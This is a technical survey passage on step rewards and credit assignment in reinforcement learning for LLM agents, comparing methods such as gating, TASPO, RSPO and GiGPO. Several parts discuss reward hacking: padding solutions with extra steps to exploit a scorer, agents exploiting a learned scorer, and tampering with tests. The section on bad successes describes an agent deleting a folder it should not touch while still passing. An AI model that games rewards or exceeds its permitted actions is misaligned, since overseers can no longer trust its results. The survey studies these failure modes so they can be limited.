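With a gate, step rewards count only if the final result is correct. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used a gate to train an agent that judges long answers. It receives two answers to a question, searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and picks the better answer. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{correct}}>0]\;\lambda\,R_{\text{tool}},$$

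where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for picking the better answer, $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for selecting the right tools, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A correct pick earns 1.5 with the right tools and 1 without them. A wrong pick earns 0, however well the agent searched.

When Hu, Shi and colleagues removed the tool reward, the agent searched too little, tended to answer from what it already knew, and performed worse. When they kept the tool reward but removed the gate, the agent searched too much, probably because correct tool calls earned points even if the final pick was wrong. With the gate in place, doubling $\lambda$ made no statistically significant difference. They don't report accuracies for the two variants that failed, and removing the gate also seems to have changed the size of the tool reward, judging by the reward ranges they list. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much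 the agent searches than about how accurately it judges.

A gate also discards correct step scores in failed attempts. Rollout B gets no credit for heating the mug, and a group whose rollouts all fail still provides no signal.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reverses the gate for this case. It uses process reward model scores only if every solution in a group is wrong, and ordinary GRPO if the outcomes differ. Groups with no correct solution are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset before training and at 39.9% after one pass of GRPO. The reversed gate improved average accuracy over six benchmarks by about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

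The reversed gate relies on the scorer where the scorer is least reliable. Agrawal, Liu and Huang found that the scores matched correctness reasonably well on easier problems and much less well on harder ones, where many correct solutions scored low. Their method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, then normalizes over the group. They prove that adding the same constant to all these sums leaves the advantages unchanged, which rules out one way of exploiting the scorer. But adding a constant to each step's score raises the sums more in longer solutions. If every step scores 0.9, the first step gets 2.7 in a three-step solution and 5.4 in a six-step one, so the model could still gain by padding its solutions with extra steps.

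A gate can also depend on the state rather than the outcome. *Gated-BEPO* (2026) adds step credit only in states where its estimates are judged trustworthy, and halves the outcome's weight there. In WebShop, this raised success from 62.5% to 75.9%. Dropping the outcome term in those states gave 75.0%, and the difference between 75.9% and 75.0% is well within the variation between runs. Keeping some outcome credit may therefore add little where the step credit is good.

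### Taking credit away from faulty turns

Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a step signal that can only lower a turn's credit. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a 397-billion-parameter model for scientific work, describes how a program marks the exact message in which the agent made a definite process error. The errors include calls that the software can't parse, invalid tool names, repeated or failed calls, and running out of turns. Each message has a weight $w$ between −1 and 1, and its advantage becomes

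$$\tilde A = \begin{cases} w\,A & \text{if } A>0,\\ A & \text{if } A\le 0.\end{cases}$$

If a successful rollout has an advantage of 1.5, a repeated failed call with a weight of 0 gets no credit, and one with a weight of −0.5 gets −0.75. The agent can't gain extra credit by adding steps, because no step gets more than the outcome alone would give it. The rule doesn't change failed rollouts, so their correct steps still get the full penalty. The report doesn't test the rule separately, so its contribution to the model's performance is unknown.

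### Reweighting the outcome advantage

The method in Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, can raise a turn's credit as well as lower it, but never changes its sign. The method, TASPO, gets its step signal from privileged guidance, which the agent has only during training. For each group of eight rollouts, it works as follows:

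1. A separate language model reads the successful rollouts and writes short pieces of guidance, such as "heat the mug before taking it to the cabinet". It has to support each one with exact quotations.

2. For each rollout in the group, the same model keeps only the guidance that applies to what happened there. Guidance based solely on that rollout doesn't count.

3. A program computes how probable the agent's model finds each action in the rollout, with and without the guidance. The average change in log-probability per token is the action's score, $d_t$.

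4. The program turns the scores into weights and multiplies the rollout's advantage $A$ by them.

With the default settings, the last step is

$$q_t = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(d_t-\bar d)}{0.5}\right), \qquad w_t = 1 + 0.2\,(q_t-\bar q), \qquad \tilde A_t = w_t\,A,$$

where a bar means the average over the rollout's turns. The weights average 1 and stay between 0.6 and 1.4.

Suppose a successful rollout has three turns, and the guidance raises the typical token probability of the heating command from 0.30 to 0.87 without affecting the other two commands. The scores are 1.065, 0 and 0, and the weights are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9. If the rollout's advantage is 1.5, the heating turn gets an advantage of 1.80 and the other two get 1.35 each, so the average is still 1.5.

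In a failed rollout, the same weights would penalize the best action most, which is the opposite of what Yang, Gan and colleagues intend. With an advantage of −0.5, heating would get −0.60 and the other turns −0.45. The sign of $A$ in the formula prevents this by changing the weights to 0.8, 1.1 and 1.1, so heating gets −0.40 and the others −0.55.

The change in probability could also serve directly as a training target. In self-distillation, the model with the guidance in its prompt acts as the teacher, and the model without it learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The table compares methods for a 3-billion-parameter agent with the same number of rollouts and updates. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are success rates, and the search figures are averages over seven question-answering datasets.

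| Training | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 31.7% | 0.8% |
| Self-distillation alone | 28.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| GRPO | 74.2% | 36.4% | 63.3% |
| GRPO with gated self-distillation (SDAR) | 84.4% | 43.4% | 68.0% |
| TASPO | 86.3% | 43.4% | 78.1% |

Without an outcome reward, the guidance helped little in ALFWorld and ruined the agent's ability to answer search questions. TASPO also beat GRPO with both of the other models tested, but it did not always beat SDAR. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, SDAR succeeded in 82.8% of WebShop tasks and TASPO in 76.4%.

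A separate ALFWorld comparison comes closest to testing reweighting on its own. GRPO reached 75.0%, GRPO with self-distillation as a second training objective reached 81.7%, and TASPO reached 87.9%. The paper lists the sources of its main results as "pending final-run verification", so some figures may still change.

Unlike GRPO, TASPO also gets guidance from a much larger language model, but this accounts for only part of the gain. When Yang, Gan and colleagues used a similar successful rollout as the guidance instead, the agent reached 81.1% success in ALFWorld, more than half of the way from GRPO's 74.2% to TASPO's 86.3%. Giving all the tokens in a turn the same weight also helped, since success fell to 79.7% when each token had its own.

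The bounds on the weights limit both the damage from bad guidance and the help from good guidance. In rollout B, the advantage for heating the mug can rise from −0.5 to −0.3 at best, so training still discourages it. If no rollout in a group succeeds, there is no guidance to extract and no advantage to reweight.

### Exploring with step rewards and learning from outcomes

Step rewards can also help an agent find successes it would otherwise miss, even if the agent itself trains only on outcome rewards. Liu, Guo and colleagues do this with RSPO (reward-swap policy optimization). They make a copy of the agent and train it for three updates on step rewards from a scorer like the one in *SPA-RL*. The copy then attempts a batch of tasks, and the researchers score these attempts by outcome alone and keep the best. The original agent trains for three updates using outcome rewards, with one-eighth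 of its data coming from the copy's attempts and the rest from its own. The cycle then repeats with a new copy.

The table shows success rates without and with RSPO, averaged over three training runs.

| Base method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% → 74.7% | 78.4% → 80.2% | 65.1% → 70.6% | 68.5% → 75.0% |
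| GiGPO | 88.8% → 90.4% | 92.4% → 95.3% | 67.4% → 75.3% | 75.3% → 77.3% |
| PPO | 68.0% → 76.6% | 80.7% → 83.1% | 57.3% → 69.3% | 70.6% → 74.0% |

Many of the individual gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but all twelve comparisons favour RSPO.

The comparison counts only the original agent's updates, though. Under the published settings, an RSPO cycle uses 336 rollouts to train the copy, 224 to collect the copy's attempts and 336 from the agent itself. GRPO uses 384 rollouts for the same three updates, so RSPO uses about 2.3 times as many. One experiment suggests that the extra rollouts don't explain the gain. When Liu, Guo and colleagues trained the copy on outcome rewards and changed nothing else, WebShop success was 64.1%, slightly below plain GRPO's 65.1% and well below RSPO's 70.6%. It is unclear how well GRPO would do if it trained for longer.

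An agent trained only on this scorer's ratings learned to exploit them. RSPO limits this by replacing the copy every three updates. In single WebShop runs, success was 66.4% with three updates per cycle and 61.7% with five or ten. The lower figure is the same as GRPO's. With longer cycles, the copy may have begun to exploit the scorer.

Adding a little random noise to the step rewards lowered success from 66.4% to 64.1%, and adding more lowered it to 60.9%, just below GRPO. With a bad scorer, the copy's attempts therefore didn't help the agent, but they hardly harmed it. Using too many of the copy's attempts was more harmful. When they made up a quarter of the training data, success fell to 54.7%.

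### Using step scores only to allocate rollouts

*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores only to decide which attempts to branch or stop. On software tasks, the agent starts four attempts, and a scorer rates each one every 13 turns. The most promising attempts split into two continuations from the same point, and attempts that score far below the others stop early. GRPO then trains the agent on all of these attempts with outcome rewards.

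On SWE-bench Verified, a 4-billion-parameter agent solved 27.2% of the tasks, compared with 22.2% for GRPO and 24.8% when attempts were split at random, so about half of the gain came from splitting itself. In FrozenLake, where the scorer was a simple measure of distance to the goal, a 0.5-billion-parameter agent reached 75.8% success, compared with 66.5% for GRPO, while random splitting lowered success to 56.3%.

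The scorer still affects the rewards in one way, because an attempt stopped early stays in the group as a failure even though the agent might have recovered. Even so, keeping these attempts gave better results on SWE-bench than leaving them out (27.2% against 25.8%). Li, Li and colleagues also warn that their scorer, a Skywork process reward model, may favour actions with longer responses. In this method, that bias would waste attempts on wordy branches but would not reward wordiness directly. Like *Math-Shepherd*-style Monte Carlo labels, the method requires an environment that can return to an intermediate state.

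*Beyond Correctness* applies a similar idea to finished solutions. It uses process scores to filter which solutions the model trains on, and this gave higher accuracy than both GRPO and the simple addition that led to reward hacking.

### Bad successes and outcomes nobody can check

These designs rely on the outcome to separate good attempts from bad ones. Suppose an agent fixes a bug after deleting a folder it shouldn't have touched, and the rollout's advantage is 1.5. Under TASPO, the deletion must still get an advantage of at least 0.9, so training makes the deletion more likely. Zhu and colleagues cap their penalties, so the deletion still scores higher than any turn of a failed attempt. Under RSPO, the attempt would count as a success worth copying. Flawed successes are common. In ALFWorld, Zhu and colleagues' method found at least one error to penalize in 62% of successful attempts.

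Shanghai AI Laboratory's weights can make a step's credit negative, but only for errors on the lab's list. Deleting a folder is a valid command, so the weights would not penalize it. Li and Shi's separate penalty channel can discourage the deletion even in a successful attempt, if someone has written a rule against it.

An agent can also pass the tests by tampering with them, which a step signal may not detect. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes precautions in the grading instead. The developers hide the reference solution and scoring tests while the agent works, remove project history that might contain the fix, and restore the original test files before grading.

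If no program can check the outcome, a developer can have a language model rate the result, as iStar did with GPT-4o for conversations in SOTOPIA. The rating determines when a gate opens, which sign an advantage has and which of the copy's attempts the agent learns from. If the model favours confident-sounding answers, none of these designs can correct that bias, because they all assume the rating is correct.

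## The three families on the same tasks

Rules, expert imitation and learned scores each require something different from a developer. Learned scores have two rows in the table because a scorer trained on rollouts and a general language model acting as a judge have very different requirements.

| Source of the step signal | Needed before training | Needed during training | What it can express | Typical error |
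|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Someone who knows what progress or a violation looks like, and often reference answers | A program that runs at each turn | Anything a program can check, such as a valid call or a forbidden action | The agent collects points without doing the task, or does nothing to avoid penalties |
| Expert | Demonstrations, often thousands | Nothing more for cloning; access to the expert for DAgger and distillation | Good actions that nobody can put into a rule | Penalizes equally good alternatives; gives poor advice in states the expert doesn't know |
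| Scorer trained on rollouts | A way to check outcomes, an agent that sometimes succeeds, and often thousands of rollouts | New rollouts and retraining as the agent changes | The chance of success, even in new situations if they resemble old ones | Overrates some wrong steps, which the agent then repeats |
| Language-model judge | Instructions, and sometimes a reference answer | A model call for each turn or attempt | Anything the instructions can describe | Passes wrong steps; changes its verdict when it can see what happened next |

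Some methods mix these sources. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes SWE-Shepherd, which trains a process reward model for software agents on labels from rules about file access, code changes, test results and repetition. The reward model may generalize beyond those rules, but its training labels don't capture anything the rules overlook.

### Imitation and learned scores in ALFWorld

Choudhury's ALFWorld experiments come closest to directly comparing imitation with learned scores. All the trained agents are 3-billion-parameter Llama models. The expert is an 8-billion-parameter agent from earlier work, which learned from feedback that GPT-4o gave using privileged information.

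| Training | Success rate | Tasks solved (of 134) | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 91.0% | 122 | 11.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 63.4% | 85 | 13.9 |
| Starting point for both methods below | 64.9% | 87 | 14.9 |
| AgentPRM, round 1 | 73.9% | 99 | 14.0 |
| AgentPRM, round 2 | 85.8% | 115 | 12.6 |
| AgentPRM, round 3 | 88.1% | 118 | 12.7 |
| InversePRM, round 1 | 82.8% | 111 | 13.1 |
| InversePRM, round 2 | 86.6% | 116 | 12.5 |

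(The paper's captions give 136 test tasks, but the percentages fit only 134.)

The clearest result comes from two agents trained on the same 10,000 demonstrations. The agent trained by cloning solved 85 tasks, and the one trained with InversePRM solved 116. Choudhury attributes the gap to the InversePRM agent's practice in the simulator, where it could learn to correct its mistakes.

The two scorers are much closer to each other. InversePRM led by 12 tasks after one round and by one task after two, and AgentPRM moved two tasks ahead after its third round. Even the 12-task lead is only about 1.8 standard errors, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

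Choudhury concludes that InversePRM needs less data, but the paper is inconsistent about how much AgentPRM used. It reports 10,000 rollouts per round when describing AgentPRM, but 70,000 when comparing it with InversePRM, even though the agents' success rates are identical in both places. InversePRM used 10,000 demonstrations and about 10,000 rollouts. If AgentPRM's first round took 70,000 rollouts, InversePRM did better with less than a third of the data. If it took 10,000, InversePRM used about as many rollouts, plus the demonstrations.

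InversePRM's early lead may also come more from exploration than from the quality of its scores. The AgentPRM agent that Choudhury prompted to try different strategies did slightly better in its first round, with no expert and an unchanged scorer. InversePRM's agent was also slow to improve on chores that involve two objects. The expert solved 16 of these 17 tasks, but InversePRM's agent solved six both before training and after the first round, while AgentPRM's solved ten after its first round.

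The comparison includes no hand-written rules. It also has no agent trained on outcomes alone with GRPO or PPO, so it can't show whether either scorer is better than giving every step equal credit.

### Other comparisons with one model

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) compared demonstrations with reinforcement learning under a fixed budget of 1,000 units. Each demonstration used 10 units and each practice attempt used 1. The tasks came from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games of a chosen size. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent first learned to imitate the demonstrations and then trained with PPO, on games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution. It was then tested on new games of that size and on games with twice as many rooms, objects and solution steps.

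| Demonstrations | Practice attempts | Success, same size | Success, larger games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 62% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 72% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% |

Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend 60 demonstrations and 400 attempts, and argue that reinforcement learning is essential for generalization. The table doesn't support this well. Compared with demonstrations alone, the recommended mix gains 4 points on the larger games and loses 10 on the others. The 4-point gain may be noise, since the result for 80 demonstrations on the larger games is far below the results on either side of it. Practice alone did worst in both columns. The comparison also assumes that one demonstration takes as much effort as ten attempts. TextWorld supplies solutions automatically, but a person may need far more than ten times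 as long to produce a demonstration as a simulator needs to run an attempt.

Comparisons of rules with learned scores disagree. In a single VisualSokoban run by Liu and colleagues, the agent solved 85.9% of puzzles with outcome rewards, 87.5% with the game's own step rewards and 93.0% with iStar's learned ones. They describe the game's rewards as "raw step penalties". If every move carries the same penalty, the rule mostly favours short solutions and doesn't distinguish good pushes from bad ones. In *SPA-RL*'s ALFWorld experiments, by contrast, a bonus for valid actions did exactly as well as the learned contributions. These results reflect the particular rules as much as the two families. TASPO's matched runs don't settle the question, because they compare ways of using a step signal rather than sources of one.

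On software tasks, Wang and Ammanabrolu compared program-checked rewards with model-based ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on 90 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming problems, and tested it on 25 others. One reward required the whole test suite to pass, and another depended on the fraction of tests passed. For the other two rewards, a model wrote the tests.

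| Reward | Reported success |
|---|---|
| No training | 4.0% |
| All tests pass | 4.2% |
| Fraction of tests passed | 22.0% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

The reward that used real tests and gave partial credit did best by a wide margin. However, the paper describes its SWE-Gym metric as the share of tests passed, which is also what that reward measures, so part of the lead may come from incomplete fixes. All four rewards judge the code, not individual turns. Partial credit here resembles the milestone fraction for phone agents. It helps only if a task has several tests to fix, and only a third of Li and Shi's repair tasks did.

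### GiGPO: step credit from repeated states

A developer can get step credit without rules, an expert or a trained scorer. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which does this with the same rollouts as GRPO. When several rollouts start from the same point, the agent often reaches the same room or web page more than once. GiGPO finds these repeated states and compares what happened after each action taken there.

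For the turn at which rollout $i$ reaches a repeated state $\tilde s$, let $R_t^{(i)}$ be the discounted reward from that turn to the end. The step advantage is

$$A^S(a_t^{(i)}) = R_t^{(i)} - \text{mean of } R \text{ over all visits to } \tilde s,$$

which one version also divides by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds it to the GRPO advantage with a weight $\omega$, set to 1 in the experiments:

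$$A(a_t^{(i)}) = A^{\text{GRPO}}(\tau_i) + \omega\,A^S(a_t^{(i)}).$$

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in WebShop. In one rollout the agent opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another it clicks "Next page" and never finds the product. Suppose the purchase gives a reward of 1 and each turn of delay reduces the return by 5%. Opening the right product then has a return of 0.950, opening the wrong one 0.857 and clicking "Next page" 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.602 gives step advantages of 0.348, 0.255 and −0.602. This ranks the actions correctly, but opening the wrong product still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from the mistake, and only the discount makes that credit lower than the credit for opening the right one. With more visits to the page, some of the agents that opened the wrong product would probably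 fail, which would lower the credit for opening it.

GiGPO treats a state as only the environment's current state, regardless of how the agent got there. Elsewhere a state has meant everything the agent has read and written, which rarely repeats. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that GiGPO needs a function that decides when two states are equivalent. If that function compares only the text on the screen, it may treat an agent holding a hot mug in front of the cabinet as equivalent to one holding a cold mug. Putting the mug in the cabinet would then get credit or blame for what happened earlier at the microwave.

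In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred during training. GiGPO beat GRPO there by 12.6 to 13.9 percentage points, depending on the model's size and whether the method divided by the standard deviation. In WebShop the lead was 6.7 to 10.6 points. Feng and colleagues used the same settings for every method and averaged over three training runs. The extra calculation took 0.54 of about 363 seconds per iteration, or 0.15%. (The paper says less than 0.002%, apparently because it gives a fraction as a percentage.)

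GiGPO is harder to beat than GRPO and needs almost nothing beyond what GRPO uses, so a step signal that doesn't beat GiGPO is hard to justify in environments where states repeat. HCAPO's hindsight scores did about as well as GiGPO, and iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop was within the variation between runs. In VisualSokoban, though, iStar was clearly better, and GiGPO hardly improved on GRPO. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) proposes a judged step score that can be added to GiGPO's advantage, so a developer can also combine the approaches.

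If no state repeats, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. *KnowGPO* (2026) points out that repeats are rare in deep search, where every query returns different text. It instead groups turns in which the agent has established the same subset of the facts needed for the answer. This makes it possible to compare turns again but brings back the work of listing those facts.

### Why results from separate papers don't make a ranking

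The same method can score very differently in two papers. With the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO solved 66.1% of WebShop tasks for Feng and colleagues and 80.1% for Liu and colleagues. This 14-point gap is larger than GiGPO's lead over GRPO in either paper. GiGPO beat GRPO in both papers, but combining their tables would wrongly rank GRPO first, because Liu and colleagues' 80.1% for GRPO is higher than Feng and colleagues' 72.8% for GiGPO. Part of the gap may come from reporting, since Liu and colleagues use the best validation score from each run.

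Even the ranking of the basic algorithms differs between studies. Feng and colleagues report 72.8% for GRPO and 54.4% for PPO with 1.5-billion-parameter agents in ALFWorld, while Wang and Ammanabrolu report 18% for GRPO and 88% for PPO in TextWorld.

Whether step rewards help also depends on the algorithm. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on TextWorld tasks, varying how often it received the game's built-in step rewards. Before training, the agent solved 29% of the tasks.

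| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (outcome only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

With a reward about every three steps, the PPO agent ended training no better than it began, while the same rewards raised RLOO's result by 20 points. A paper that tested only this frequency would therefore have reported that step rewards do harm if it used PPO, or that they are a large success if it used RLOO. The figures include no measure of spread, so PPO's 29% could also be the result of one bad run.

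In the credit-assignment survey cited earlier, Zhang checked how 42 papers report their experiments. The sample isn't random, and most of the papers propose methods for agents. Forty compare their method with equal credit, and 39 test it without its new component. Only 19 fully match the model, data and budget with the baseline, and another 21 match them partly. Ten repeat the training itself, and 21 report no uncertainty. An earlier version of the survey listed reported gains, but Zhang removed the list because differences between the experiments made such a ranking invalid.

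Sampling budgets are easy to mismatch because many methods, such as RSPO, use extra rollouts. Jung and colleagues include a useful control, a version of GRPO that uses the extra sampling to run more of its ordinary rollouts. If this version does as well as the new method, the benefit came from the extra sampling, not the step credit.

### Larger models and longer tasks

None of these comparisons between families uses a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Good methods are also becoming hard to tell apart on ALFWorld, since an agent with 90% success fails only about 13 of the 134 test tasks.

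Much of what an agent learns in these simulators is probably specific to them. Feng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model without training in either environment. It solved 60.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 35.9% of WebShop tasks, while a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with GiGPO solved 86.7% and 65.0%. Skills may not carry over even between text games. When Wang and Ammanabrolu cloned demonstrations from ALFWorld and then trained the agent in TextWorld, its policy quickly collapsed, and the same happened when they switched the two environments.

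Learned scorers also have a transfer problem. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* cites ProcessBench results in which trained process reward models did worse than prompted general models on material unlike their training data.

Task length may matter more than model size. According to Zhang, researchers have tested credit-assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, far fewer than many software tasks take. Zhang expects precise step credit to become more worthwhile as tasks get longer, but found no systematic study of whether compute is better spent on precise credit or on more rollouts. WebShop tasks are too short to test this for web agents, since HCAPO's trained agents finished them in about six turns.

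The limited evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that an agent trained with outcome-only GRPO loses its advantage over the untrained one when it has fewer turns. GiGPO and PPO reduced this problem in the simple game FrozenLake, but neither did so effectively in multi-turn programming or database queries. The paper attributes this to reliable step credit being harder to obtain in those tasks. Both methods derive their step credit from outcomes, so the result doesn't rule out that a good rule or an expert would help.

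In code repair, *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports a cleaner test. Two training runs started from the same partly trained agent and used the same overall reward, but one also weighted each step by a process score. The agent from that run produced correct repairs 53.0% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the other, and its attempts were shorter. The reported percentages are consistent with 400 test attempts per agent, which would make the difference about 1.4 standard errors.

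Developers can copy the whole working environment for a software task, which they can't do with a live website. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses such copies to run alternative actions from the same point and assign credit to each step based on the results. Like GiGPO, this method compares actions taken from identical states. It doesn't have to wait for a state to recur, but it requires extra runs.

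Researchers have tried imitation, learned scores and rules on software tasks, but their agents and budgets differed too much to rank the three. DAgger's gains on SWE-bench Verified were the largest, though they depended on an expert much better than the agent.
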